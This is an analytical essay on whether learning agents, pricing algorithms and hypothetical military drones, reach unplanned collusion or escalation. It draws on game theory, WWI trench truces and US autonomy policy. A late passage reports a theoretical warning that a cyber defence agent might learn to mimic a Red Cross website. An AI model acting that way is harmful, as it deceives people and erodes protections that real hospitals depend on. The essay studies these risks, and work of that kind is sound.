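Brown and MacKay (2019) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that speed alone can raise prices, using a model in which no firm punishes another. They built the model to explain what they saw among online retailers. According to Friberg, their data are the prices of over-the-counter allergy drugs at five retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Some retailers changed prices far more often than others, and the fast ones reacted quickly to the slow ones and undercut them.

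Friberg illustrates the mechanism with two firms that have no costs. Each sells

12 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

If firms L and F set prices simultaneously, each charges 4 and earns 32. Now suppose that F buys software that immediately sets the best reply to L's price, which is (12 + L's price)/4. When L raises its price by 1, F's price now rises by 0.25, so L loses fewer customers than it would if F's price stayed fixed. L's sales become 15 − 1.75 × L's price, so its best price is 4.29. F's software responds with 4.07. L earns 32.14 and F earns 33.15.

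Both firms charge more and earn more, although F only maximises its immediate profit. A single owner of both firms would charge 6, so the average collusion index here is only about 0.09.

This simple version does not fit the German results well. It predicts higher prices when only one station has the faster software, but Assad and colleagues found no change in such markets. An effect this small might be hard to detect, though, and Brown and MacKay's full model also lets both firms choose rules that respond to each other's prices.

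Faster reactions can also support traditional tacit collusion, even without learning. Friberg's example uses the same payoffs as the patrol drones. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation sustains collusion only if the discount factor is at least 1/2. If a faster reaction reduces the payoff for undercutting from 5 to 4, the threshold drops to 1/3.

### Rules that reset the price

Leon Musolff studied sellers on Amazon's marketplace using data from a company that supplies them with repricing software. According to Friberg, a seller can set the program to slightly undercut a rival until the price reaches a floor, then either stay there or jump back up to a maximum price.

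When sellers choose to have the price jump back up at the floor, prices move in cycles much like the Edgeworth cycles of Klein's programs. Suppose an item costs sellers 10, and the rule lowers the price by 1 at a time from 20 to a floor of 14 before resetting it. The average price over the cycle is 17. In a textbook Edgeworth cycle, sellers would keep undercutting down to 10, for an average of 15, and the average would fall further while each waited there for the other to raise its price first.

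In Musolff's model, rules of this kind could raise prices considerably in the long run. A person chose the floor, the maximum and the jump, and the software learned none of them. People may also raise prices directly. Matthew Leisten of the US Federal Trade Commission interprets price cycles at Australian petrol stations as the result of algorithms undercutting each other and managers stepping in to raise the price again.

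### Sweden, Brazil and the laboratory

Unlike the German researchers, Friberg knew which software each large Swedish chain used and exactly when individual stations switched to AI. His data run from January 2021 to August 2023. AI stations changed their prices much more often and in smaller steps than comparable stations, and had slightly lower margins. Friberg later adds in *Pricing Algorithms* (2025) that the AI stations charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak in demand.

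This is consistent with the German study. Only a handful of stations, all from one chain, used AI, so learning programs were unlikely to compete with one another. In Germany, too, margins stayed the same when only some of the stations in a market adopted AI. Friberg also warns that harmful effects could take longer to appear than the period his data cover.

His findings on rule-based software are more relevant to the German evidence. Three of the four large Swedish chains use such software, and two of those three share a supplier. Prices were similar whether or not rivals in a market shared a supplier. In markets with two stations, the rule-based programs responded to price cuts faster than the chain that set its prices by hand. The German case for learned collusion rested partly on fast responses to price cuts, but the Swedish programs responded fast without learning.

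Swedish chains also follow each other's prices closely through methods that predate pricing algorithms. Konkurrensverket (2024), the country's competition authority, attributes this to price leadership, in which one company changes its prices first and the others follow, and to public disclosure of prices.

In Brazil, the authorities investigated Aprix, a company that recommends daily prices to petrol stations. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes how economists in the investigation compared client stations with others in the same towns between 2015 and 2022. Petrol and ethanol prices rose by 0.02 to 0.03 reais per litre more at client stations than at the others, generally about 1 per cent of the price or less. The German percentages are shares of the margin, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The economists had no adoption dates and treated early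 2020 as the starting point for all clients. If nearby stations raised their prices in response, the comparison would understate the effect.

The economists warned that the difference did not establish causation. Aprix settled in April 2026 without a finding of collusion, and the settlement left its algorithm unchanged but required the company to keep clients' data separate. Human decisions could also explain the higher prices. Aprix's brochure taught station owners the prisoner's dilemma, and its webinars advised them against discounts: "Lowering price almost never pays off. Resist!"

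People can also weaken the effect. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in a laboratory market chose whether to use a pricing algorithm that colluded when it played against itself. The experiment produced only limited evidence that the algorithm raised prices, because participants repeatedly overrode or undercut it, which discouraged others from adopting it. Firms that already believe such software is profitable might adopt it more readily.

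### From higher prices to their cause

Lee calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "substantial". Harrington writes that nobody has yet documented learned collusion in an actual market. Both can be right, because evidence that prices rise after firms adopt pricing software does not show that the software learned to collude.

Investigators need access to the programs to separate the causes. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and Brazil's authority obtained Aprix's source code. If a program learns, its source code would not be enough, because its behaviour also depends on its training. Investigators would need copies saved before and after the prices rose, and would have to run them against different rivals.

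Any two automated systems can likewise settle into a stable pattern for different reasons. Suppose the two patrol drones have kept their distance for a year. They may have learned to do so from their encounters. But both sides may also have bought similar avoidance software, or each drone may react so quickly that the other gains nothing by pushing in, or engineers may have made one of them more cautious in an update. An analyst with only the flight records could not tell which explanation was correct.

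## Which military contests leave room for an unplanned equilibrium

For the two patrol drones, mutual restraint corresponds to high prices and mutual attack to competition. Two firms that both charge a lot earn more than they would by competing, and two drones that both keep their distance get 3 each instead of 1. If the pricing results carry over to military learners at all, they therefore suggest that the drones would tend towards restraint. Calvano and colleagues' programs reached an average profit gain of 0.85. Drones with the same gain would average 2.7 per encounter, for example by both holding back 85 per cent of the time and clashing the other 15 per cent.

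Attacking is the equilibrium of a single encounter, so drones that attack each other in every encounter have failed to collude, and we don't need a theory of learning to explain their behavior. The claim that learning agents will escalate in ways nobody planned needs assumptions that most of the pricing experiments do not provide.

### What escalation requires

One such premise is that retaliation does real damage. In the simulated market, a price war took only 3 to 4 per cent off the discounted profit of the program that had cut its price. A military reprisal can sink a ship, and a cabinet, instead of a learning program, may then make the next decision.

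Errors also become more harmful. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) reports two tournaments in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with exactly the drones' payoffs. Tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won both. Each program always knew what the other had done. Suppose instead that both drones play tit for tat and that their sensors occasionally mistake one move for the other, equally often in both directions. One misreading turns the calm into a series of alternating attacks. A later one either restores the calm or sets both drones attacking at once. However rare the misreadings are, each of the four combinations of moves occurs in a quarter of the encounters in the long run. With the drones' payoffs, each side then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, still well above the 1 it gets from a clash.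 If a clash gives each side −10 instead of 1, the average is −0.5.

In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod calls such misunderstandings the most important criticism of simple reciprocity and says the remedy is a little generosity. There is some evidence from real crises that measured replies work. The memoir cites Paul Huth's study of 58 cases between 1885 and 1983 in which a state tried to deter an immediate threat. Matching the attacker's military moves raised the chance of success by 33 per cent, compared with doing less or doing more. Huth's defenders were governments that could judge what a threat meant, whereas most of the pricing programs in the 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso answered even a price rise with a price cut. A drone that responded the same way would attack a rival that had just given it more room than usual.

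When a military agent explores by trying random moves, some of those moves can be attacks. A random low price from a pricing program gives some shoppers a bargain, but a random intrusion by a drone endangers someone, and the other side cannot tell whether it was an experiment or an order. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, each program makes about 250,000 random choices before exploration dies out (1 divided by the decay rate of 0.000004). If a military agent followed the same schedule and could only attack or hold back, about half of those choices would be attacks.

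Learners can also get stuck in the worse of two stable patterns. Epivent and Lambin reported something similar in a market, where some programs settled on outcomes worse than the one-shot equilibrium. In a contest between drones, this risk depends on the payoffs.

### Four games with the same two moves

No international sovereign enforces agreements between states, but Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states can still realise common interests through tacit cooperation. How easily they do so depends partly on the game they are in. The table gives one side's payoffs in four symmetric games where each side either holds back (Hold) or pushes in (Probe). The last column assumes that the rival holds with probability p regardless of past play.

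| Game | Both hold | Both probe | Lone prober | Lone holder | Hold pays more on average if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | never |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | p is above 2/3 |
| Chicken | 3 | −10 | 5 | 1 | p is below 11/13 |
| Zero-sum contest | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | never |

The prisoner's dilemma is the drones' original game. Probing gives a drone a higher payoff in any single encounter, so restraint has to depend on how the rival responds or on coupling. Permanent retaliation can sustain restraint if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, but the single round of retaliation in win-stay, lose-shift cannot. A drone that probes once gains 2 and then loses 2 in each later encounter in which both probe, so two rounds of retaliation deter it if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Drones would therefore have to learn a harsher strategy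 than many of the pricing programs did.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Two states that would both prefer to keep their missile forces off alert are in a similar position. If the rival stays off alert, a state gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by going on alert. If the rival goes on alert, a state gets 2 by going on alert too and 0 by staying off. Both can stay off alert without threats or patience, as long as each is confident enough that the other will do the same.

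Learners may never acquire that confidence. While both choose at random, each faces a rival that holds half the time, so Hold averages 2 and Probe averages 2.5, and both begin to favour Probe. As exploration fades, each side probes more often, the estimated value of Hold falls towards 0, and the pair ends up probing in every encounter for 2 each. They reach this escalatory equilibrium without an aggressive designer or any retaliation, even though neither side gains from attacking a rival that holds.

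The calculation applies to learners that simply compare average payoffs, and the result could change if the learners are coupled or have strong initial preferences. Coupled learners, which always make the same move, would compare a payoff of 4 for holding with 2 for not holding and hold from then on, but opposing militaries are unlikely to run the same software in step. If both drones begin with a preference for Hold, it keeps the higher average payoff as long as fewer than two thirds of their moves are random. The same two learning rules can therefore produce lasting calm or lasting hostility, depending on the drones' initial preferences.

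In chicken, two drivers race towards each other until one swerves. The game is much the same for warships on a collision course. Against a rival that chooses at random, Hold averages 2 and Probe averages −2.5, so both learners begin by holding. Once fewer than about 31 per cent of choices are random, each rival holds more than 11/13 of the time, and Probe has the higher average payoff for both. Whichever program switches first starts to get 5. The other gets 1 by holding against a constant prober and would lose 10 by probing back, so it continues to hold.

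Chance largely determines which side yields, much as it determined which firm did better when Calvano and colleagues' programs settled on unequal prices. Between two navies, the result would look peaceful, but one state would always give way without anyone on its side having decided that it should.

Correcting this could be dangerous. Suppose the yielding side's engineers notice the pattern and install a program that always probes. The other program's estimates are 5 for Probe and 3 for Hold, so it probes as usual and the ships collide. With a learning rate of 0.15, its estimate for Probe drops to 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.75. It then holds, but earns only 1, which lowers its estimate for Hold to 2.70. That is still below 2.75, so it probes again, and a second collision lowers its estimate for Probe to 0.84. From then on it yields. The program needs only two collisions to learn this, but two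 collisions would be a serious crisis for the governments involved.

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that commanders who use autonomous systems in a crisis effectively commit themselves in advance, because the systems will carry out pre-specified actions even if the commanders would rather they did not. In chicken, committing not to swerve can be an advantage, since a rival that knows you cannot swerve does best to swerve itself. If both sides commit this way, they collide. Patient sides can avoid both collision and one-sided yielding by treating whoever probes first as the side that must yield from then on. A drone that probes gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so mutual restraint can last if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

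A zero-sum contest leaves nothing to collude over, because the two scores always add up to 0 and no outcome can be better for both sides than another. Firms that keep prices high share a gain that comes from their customers, and drones that hold back in the other three games share the benefit of avoiding damage. Two drones scored only on the territory they take from each other have no such gain to share. Repeating the game doesn't change this, because each side can guarantee itself an average of at least 0 by always probing, and the two averages can't both be above 0.

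Restraint can be hopeless even in a game that is not zero-sum. In Deadlock, for example, both sides prefer mutual attack to mutual restraint. Joanne Gowa's *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), a review of Axelrod's book, cites work by Downs, Rocke and Siverson suggesting that some arms races are Deadlocks because of strong domestic support for more weapons.

### The reward decides which game the agents play

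A drone learns to play the game defined by the reward its designers write, which can differ from its state's own payoffs. Designers may, for example, reward a drone with its own score minus its opponent's. Any outcome in which both sides do equally well then counts as 0. If only one side probes, it scores 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the stag hunt and 4 in chicken, and the other side loses the same amount. All three games become zero-sum, and probing is the best reply whatever the opponent does. In chicken, this holds even though two probers collide and each lose 10, because the collision also counts as 0 under this reward.

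Axelrod made the same point about people. A note in Gowa's review quotes his remark that when players seek relative gains, always defecting becomes the only dominant strategy, no matter how likely the game is to continue.

Even partial rivalry has an effect. Suppose the reward is a drone's own payoff minus a fraction λ of its opponent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent retaliation can then sustain restraint only if

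δ ≥ (2 + 3λ)/(4 + λ).

This is the familiar 1/2 when λ = 0, 0.78 when λ = 1/2, and 1 when λ = 1. Designers who want their drones to do somewhat better than the enemy's may not realise they are also making restraint harder to sustain.

Leaving a harm out of the reward can cause a similar problem. Two states may be playing chicken, with a collision worth −10 to each, while their engineers reward only patrol coverage and give each drone 2 when both probe. A drone that probes instead of holding then earns 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival probes. Both drones learn to probe, even though their governments would want at least one of them to hold.

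CNAS notes that agents in the computer strategy games StarCraft and Dota 2 showed superhuman aggressiveness, though it doubts that those particular models would transfer well to combat. Both games have a winner and a loser, so this aggression is little evidence of what the same learning methods would produce with a reward that both sides could increase together.

A mismatch between the agents' rewards and their governments' aims can also favour restraint. Two governments may be in a war of attrition, where each counts the other's losses as its own gain. If their drones earn rewards for staying in the air and receive large penalties when the enemy damages them, the drones may learn to leave each other alone, which their commanders would consider a failure.

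### Bargaining without talking

A model with only two moves makes restraint look simpler than it is. A real patrol chooses its distance, speed, altitude and use of jamming, so the two sides also have to settle on what counts as holding back. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents who cannot or will not talk still bargain through their actions, and that they tend to converge on limits that stand out to both. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without a prior arrangement. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

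Limits in war work similarly, in Schelling's account. Two armies can recognise "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "a little gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. A river makes a better boundary than an unmarked line a few miles away. CNAS gives two later examples of apparent tacit restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons.

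A landmark helps only if both sides notice it. Officers on both coasts know where the median line runs on the chart, but to a learning program it is just another position unless the designers include the line in what the program observes. In the pricing experiments, which give some idea of how learners coordinate without landmarks, longer price lists weakened coordination. The 2026 audit attributes this to thin exploration, but a short price list may also help in the way a landmark does, by leaving few prices for two programs to coordinate on. Patrols with many possible positions would be more like a market with a long price list.

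People can also act on a general instruction. CNAS gives the example of "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and argued in 2021 that no AI system could follow such guidance. Language models can now interpret an order like that, but a tabular Q-learner cannot represent it. An officer following the order has to make the kind of guess Schelling described, about where the other side draws the line.

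### Truces that no commander ordered

The most famous case of restraint that commanders did not choose comes from the First World War. Tony Ashworth's *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, a sociologist's study based on soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs, describes a system the men called "live and let live". Large battles took up only about a tenth of soldiers' time in combat. The rest of the time, small units could often choose how hard to fight.

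Axelrod treats the opposing battalions as players, drawing on Ashworth's evidence. Each had about 1,000 men, half of them in the front line at any time, and faced the same enemy across 100 to 400 yards for long periods. They could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Axelrod argues that weakening the enemy was always worthwhile in the short run, because it improved a battalion's chances if headquarters ordered a major battle there. But both battalions did better if neither tried to weaken the other than if both did, which makes the contest a prisoner's dilemma. He describes the war between the high commands as close to zero-sum. The Allies expected Germany to run out of men first, so they counted equal losses as a gain.

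Many truces began by coincidence. By November 1914, both sides were bringing up rations at about the same time after dark, and the front was quiet while they did it. According to Yvonne Chiu's essay *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* (Institute for Advanced Study), 100,000 British and German soldiers stopped fighting at Christmas, and some met between the lines. Crocker (2016), in *The Christmas Truce*, argues that this truce grew out of static trench conditions and the soldiers' professionalism, not out of defiance. Bad weather also stopped the shooting in some places, and the men did not always start again when it cleared.

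Headquarters court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions for arranging truces openly, so later restraint had to be unspoken. In the summer of 1915, a soldier wrote that it would be easy to shell the crowded supply road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then stop the British rations too. A truce that began at mealtimes could spread to other hours, and units copied their neighbours.

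The men enforced these arrangements with threats. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they made a hole, to show what they could do. A unit that went beyond the accepted level of violence could expect two or three shots back for each of its own. Much of the remaining fire became a ritual. One British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, so punctually that some Germans crawled out to watch the shell burst. This looked like fighting to headquarters. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof of a patrol.

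Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the departing men told their replacements the terms of the local truce, so a truce could continue after the men who started it had left. Pricing programs don't pass on terms this way, and most of their coordination vanished when researchers paired them with new opponents. Military software would fall somewhere in between, since a replacement drone can run an exact copy of the old program. A software update on the opposing side would disrupt coordination more than a replacement drone would.

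Raids ended the system. Headquarters ordered groups of 10 to 200 men to attack enemy trenches and kill or capture whoever was there. A successful raid produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties, so soldiers could not fake either. Axelrod explains that the victims of a raid did not know whether to expect another, and the raiders did not know when the reprisal would come. Headquarters also controlled the size of reprisals, so the local men could no longer let a quarrel die down. The British command had introduced raids to show the French that it was doing its part, not to break the truces.

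### Whether the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma

The truces look like a human version of tacit collusion, but critics doubt that soldiers needed threats to stop shooting. Gowa raised the objection in her review, and Andrew Gelman developed it in *Methodology as ideology* (2008). Firing a rifle reveals the shooter's position, so a soldier does better to keep his head down whether or not the enemy is shooting. *When do stories work?* (Gelman and Basbøll, 2014) concludes that ducking and not shooting was a stable equilibrium, and that commanders on both sides had to change the game to make their men fight. It also cites Colonel S. L. A. Marshall's estimate that only a quarter of American soldiers in a position to fire in the Second World War did so, though it notes that he may have fabricated the figure. *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), a Marginal Revolution blog post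 by an economist persuaded by Gelman, concludes that in this case it is the fighting that needs explaining.

Suppose that probing exposes the attacking drone and lowers its payoff by c, whatever the rival does. A lone prober then gets 5 − c, and each drone gets 1 − c if both probe. If c is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the minimum δ at which permanent retaliation sustains restraint falls to (2 − c)/4. If c is between 1 and 2, the game is chicken. If c is above 2, Hold is the best reply to either move, so restraint requires no memory or punishment.

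An order to attack has the opposite effect. If headquarters can add a bonus b to each probing payoff, or impose an equal penalty for holding, the minimum δ rises to (2 + b)/4. At b = 2, it reaches 1, and the soldiers no longer gain anything from a truce. Headquarters could not tell a shot aimed to kill from one aimed to miss, so it could not apply such incentives until raids gave it something it could check.

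The historical evidence does not establish how large c was, and c probably differed between soldiers. A note in Gowa's review quotes Ashworth's observation that the chance of survival fell as the volume of fire rose. This explains why both sides benefited from mutual restraint, but not whether a single shot helped the man who fired it. Gelman's account seems the more natural one for an infantryman in a trench, but it fits the artillery less well. Gunners were much less vulnerable to retaliation, and Axelrod describes the infantry giving them delicacies and asking new artillery observers not to start trouble. The threats and the three-for-one reprisals would also be hard to explain if nobody ever had a reason to fire first.

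Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) argue in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that even if the payoffs fit, the game explains little of what happened. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, overwhelmingly between non-elite units, and the prisoner's dilemma does not explain why. Tit for tat predicts no breaches, yet breaches were common. Many truces also broke down for reasons other than raids, including friction between front-line troops and the rest of their army. The soldiers understood reciprocity and often wrote about it, so Northcott and Alexandrova think that Ashworth's history already gives the explanation.

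Seiyama (2018) notes in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?* that if two sides play strict tit for tat, one shot should set off an endless chain of reprisals, yet the trench truces survived snipers, shelling and retaliation. Seiyama suggests that the soldiers used their moves to send messages and chose when to be tolerant. Axelrod writes in his memoir that he picked the trench truces from a huge number of historical events as an illustration, and did not expect the case to convince people.

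These objections weaken the comparison with pricing programs more than they weaken the case for unplanned restraint. Soldiers on both sides held back for long periods, against their commanders' wishes and often without speaking to the enemy. But they did so by understanding their situation, and Axelrod says their strategies came from deliberate thought as well as experience. They also began to care about the outcome for its own sake. After one salvo interrupted a quiet spell, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. Q-learners could reproduce the stable pattern without that understanding, but they would also lack the judgement that helped the men stop a breach from spreading.

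If Gelman's version is right, learning agents can reach restraint more easily. Where probing by itself lowers an agent's reward enough, even a learner without memory will discover that holding earns more reward, and it will go on holding against an opponent it has never met. Restraint that rests on threats would be more fragile, because the threats may work only within the pair that learned them. Commanders could undo either kind of restraint by adding a large enough bonus for attacking to the drones' reward. If the reward counted actual hits, they would not have to check whether the drones were shooting to miss.

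## When military systems learn, and against whom

The pricing programs needed far more practice against each other than opposing armed forces usually get. The 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' programs took to settle would last just under ten days at one round a second, and more than 2,300 years at one a day. The 50,000 rounds of Frick's neural networks would last about 14 hours at the faster rate and 137 years at the slower one.

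Opponents can therefore learn from each other by trial and error only if their contest is very fast, as between a jammer and a radio, or if most of the learning happens outside their real encounters. Language models may be an exception, because some were keeping prices high within tens of rounds, and daily patrols would provide that many rounds in a month or two.

### What armed forces have in service

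Public sources offer little evidence that weapons now in service learn while in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems that use AI and marks 14 of them as deployed, based on public information from 2019 to 2024. The list gives each system's purpose, such as coordinating drone swarms, but not how its software learns. The paper describes older autonomous weapons as typically rule-based and non-adaptive, and counts adaptivity among the challenges of newer ones. It defines adaptivity as behaviour shifting in response to new inputs. A policy that stays fixed after training can also do this, so calling a weapon adaptive does not show that it learns.

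According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), no country has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, find a target and choose how to strike it. Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Drones in Ukraine already routinely use software to recognise targets or help with navigation, but people still make most of the decisions that could add up to restraint or escalation. A typical strike by a single small drone involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

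The same CSIS paper describes Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems and "learning from every engagement", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier judgement. The phrase may refer to learning by engineers and officers rather than by the drones' software.

### Learning in simulation

A simulator removes the time limit because a computer can play games so quickly. At 2.5 thousandths of a second per game, the speed in the Atlatl study below, 850,000 simulated war games take about 35 minutes. Much of the research on learning combat agents uses simulators. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights between such agents. One entrant, PHANG-MAN, switched between specialised flying policies during a fight. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reviews that agent and develops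 others for war games. Black found it useful to let a learned policy make the high-level decisions while scripted programs carried them out. A version with learned policies at several levels of command did not perform better in its first tests.

The simulator has to include an opponent, which the developer has to invent because there are few records of how a rival navy behaves in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) makes a similar point about software for detecting nuclear attacks, which would have to learn from simulated data because there is no large collection of real attacks.

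If the engineers of drones A and B each train their drone against a model of the other, the two drones will be like the rematched pricing programs when they first meet. Those programs' coordination mostly vanished when they faced partners from other training sessions. Both engineering teams could see months of calm simulated patrols and then hostility in the first real week.

Training military agents in identical simulators would probably not make their restraint carry over to new opponents, because some pricing programs that differed only in their random numbers still lost their high prices when rematched. Restraint should still carry over when holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, since it then doesn't depend on a shared convention.

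### The Atlatl study

Most war games reward winning, and an agent can learn to win without any convention. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025) studied this case in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* with Atlatl, a game that Darken wrote at the Naval Postgraduate School. Red and Blue units, such as infantry and artillery, take turns to move or shoot on a hexagonal grid. Each side earns rewards from combat and from holding urban areas.

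Both sides share one table of estimates. The estimate for a move is its immediate reward plus the value of the next position if the same side moves again, or minus that value if the opponent moves next. If Red gains 3 by shooting and leaves Blue to move in a position worth 2 to Blue, the shot is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to Red. Anderson and colleagues prove that in a finite game without chance, this method finds the exact values if both sides keep trying every move in every position during training. Each side then has a policy that guarantees it a minimum score against any opponent, including one it never trained against. The two sides cannot both gain by colluding, because the game is zero-sum.

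Training can visit every position in a small Atlatl scenario with about 13,000 positions. The main test scenario has around a billion, so training has to stop after visiting a small fraction of them. A single player's final estimates would still predict its score correctly, because it alone decides which positions it reaches. But an opponent can steer the game into positions that training never covered. The pricing programs have a similar weakness, which is why the 2026 audit could find profitable plans against them in situations they had rarely visited.

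Anderson and colleagues tested the trained policies against 16 scripted opponents. Red did worse than its estimates against some of them, while Blue happened to do no worse than its estimates against any. The researchers then rotated the 16 opponents through the training games and stopped only when no new positions appeared and the estimates no longer changed. This training took about 500,000 games, or some 20 minutes of computing. The new policies did at least as well as their estimates against every scripted opponent.

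The guarantee covers only the opponents on the list, which a military developer would have to draw up from intelligence about the enemy. A real enemy who learned something unexpected would not be covered. The protection also made the estimates more cautious in the longer training runs, partly because the agents spent much of their exploration on the listed opponents.

### Retraining between encounters

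A force can also record its encounters, train a new version of its software on the recordings and deploy it. If its rival does the same, each new version responds to the other side's previous one, so the two sides learn jointly, but slowly. A side that updates monthly takes only 12 learning steps a year, though each step can include millions of simulated rounds.

Suppose both patrol drones have held back for a year because each would respond to any intrusion by retaliating forever. The recordings contain no intrusions, so A's engineers have to assume how B would respond to one, perhaps without noticing that they are doing so. If their model of B retaliates, the new version of A will hold back. If their model repeats what B did all year, pushing in appears to earn 5 per encounter instead of 3, so the new version pushes in. B then retaliates, and the calm ends.

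With this second kind of model, the result depends on the game the drones are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides push in once each has updated. In the stag hunt, a year of calm leads to more calm, because against a rival that holds back, holding back earns 4 and pushing in earns 3.

The game of chicken is less stable. If A updates first, it starts to push in, and B's next version learns to give way. If both update on the same day, both push in and collide. If the engineers use only the latest month's recordings, the next versions both expect a rival that pushes in, so both hold back, and a month later they collide again. Using the whole record makes things worse at first, because after 12 calm months it would take three months of collisions before holding back looked better on average. Nobody would have planned the first collision, though somebody would presumably intervene after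 it.

Armed forces want faster updates. The mission of the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to start operating by October 2027, includes helping the military to "operationalize adaptation" (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This could mean redesigning drones or rewriting tactics as well as retraining software. Many software updates probably concern recognition, for example when the enemy changes its camouflage. Such an update helps a drone find its target but does not teach it when to hold back. The drift described above requires updates to the policy that chooses between holding back and attacking.

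### Learning in the field

A program that learns during its encounters has to explore, which is unacceptable with live weapons even at a low rate. Suppose a drone meets its rival ten times a day and, in one encounter out of a thousand, chooses at random between holding back and attacking, with equal odds. It would make almost two attacks a year that nobody had ordered, and a fleet of 500 such drones would make about 900.

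The drone would also learn very little from them. It would need 11 years to try attacking 20 times, about the number of times the pricing programs randomly tried each price in each situation. It would have to repeat this for every situation it could distinguish.

Developers could limit random choices to harmless ones, such as which of several approved routes to fly. The drone's estimate of the value of attacking would then stay where the simulator left it. The drone could not learn restraint from the real rival's retaliation, because it would never provoke any.

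Jamming and cyber defence are better suited to learning in the field, because many errors do little harm and the rounds are short. An adaptive jammer tries different signals and keeps the ones that disrupt the enemy's radios, while the radios look for frequencies that still work. At ten exchanges a second, 850,000 rounds take just under a day. By the early 2010s DARPA was funding research on jammers that learn, but governments publish little about what jammers in service can do.

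Jamming is mostly close to zero-sum, but both sides may need the same frequencies, and a jammer can block its own side's radios. Two opposing jammers could therefore learn to leave a shared band alone without being ordered to. This is speculative, but the jammers would interact quickly and repeatedly, and both sides would gain from restraint, as in the pricing experiments.

Published work on cyber defence is mostly at the research stage. Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, trained an attacker and a defender together in a simulated computer network. During training, a central program received both sides' observations and estimated the value of every pair of moves. It then calculated the equilibrium of the resulting table of values and moved each agent's policy towards it. The defender improved steadily against an attacker called B-line.

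Real enemies do not share a central program. Xie and colleagues treat the contest as zero-sum, and they note that when a game has several equilibria, different equilibria can produce different estimates. This matters little in a zero-sum game, because each side gets the same value in every equilibrium. In a contest with room for restraint, two states could train their drones towards different equilibria, and each side's drones would then meet an opponent that behaves differently from the one they were trained to face.

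Field learning could also weaken restraints that people have already established. According to the Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), the researchers Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese warn that a cyber defence agent might learn to disguise its network as a Red Cross website, because attackers who respect the emblem would call off their attacks. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has reported a case. If agents did this often, attackers might stop trusting the emblem, and real hospitals would lose some of its protection.

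### What US rules require when a system changes

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon had not issued the new version by late July (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). The January 2023 text remains a useful guide, although a revision may have changed the rules since.

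The 2023 directive does not mention learning, but it requires appropriate testing of "any further changes to the system" after a weapon's first operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features still work. Each new operating state also needs its own tests. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, which arguably covers a learned table of estimates. A separate Department of Defense manual on testing explicitly covers machine learning and "other forms of adaptive algorithms".

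A weapon that learns in simulation and then stops needs one round of tests, but one that its developers retrain every month needs a new round every month. The directive encourages them to automate the tests where feasible. If a weapon updates itself after every encounter, no fixed version exists to test, so a strict reading of the directive would rule out most learning in the field. The Department of Defense (2025) acknowledges in a guidebook that rapid changes already make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

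Senior officials must also reapprove some autonomous weapons if the algorithms or expected adversary countermeasures have changed substantially since the last approval. A rival's learning could therefore trigger a new review even if the weapon had not changed. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

The exemptions matter more for learning systems, because the systems best suited to learning in the field are among those with the lightest oversight under this directive. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an unarmed patrol drone that forces others off their route. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which seem to include many jammers, are exempt from the senior review but not from the testing rules.

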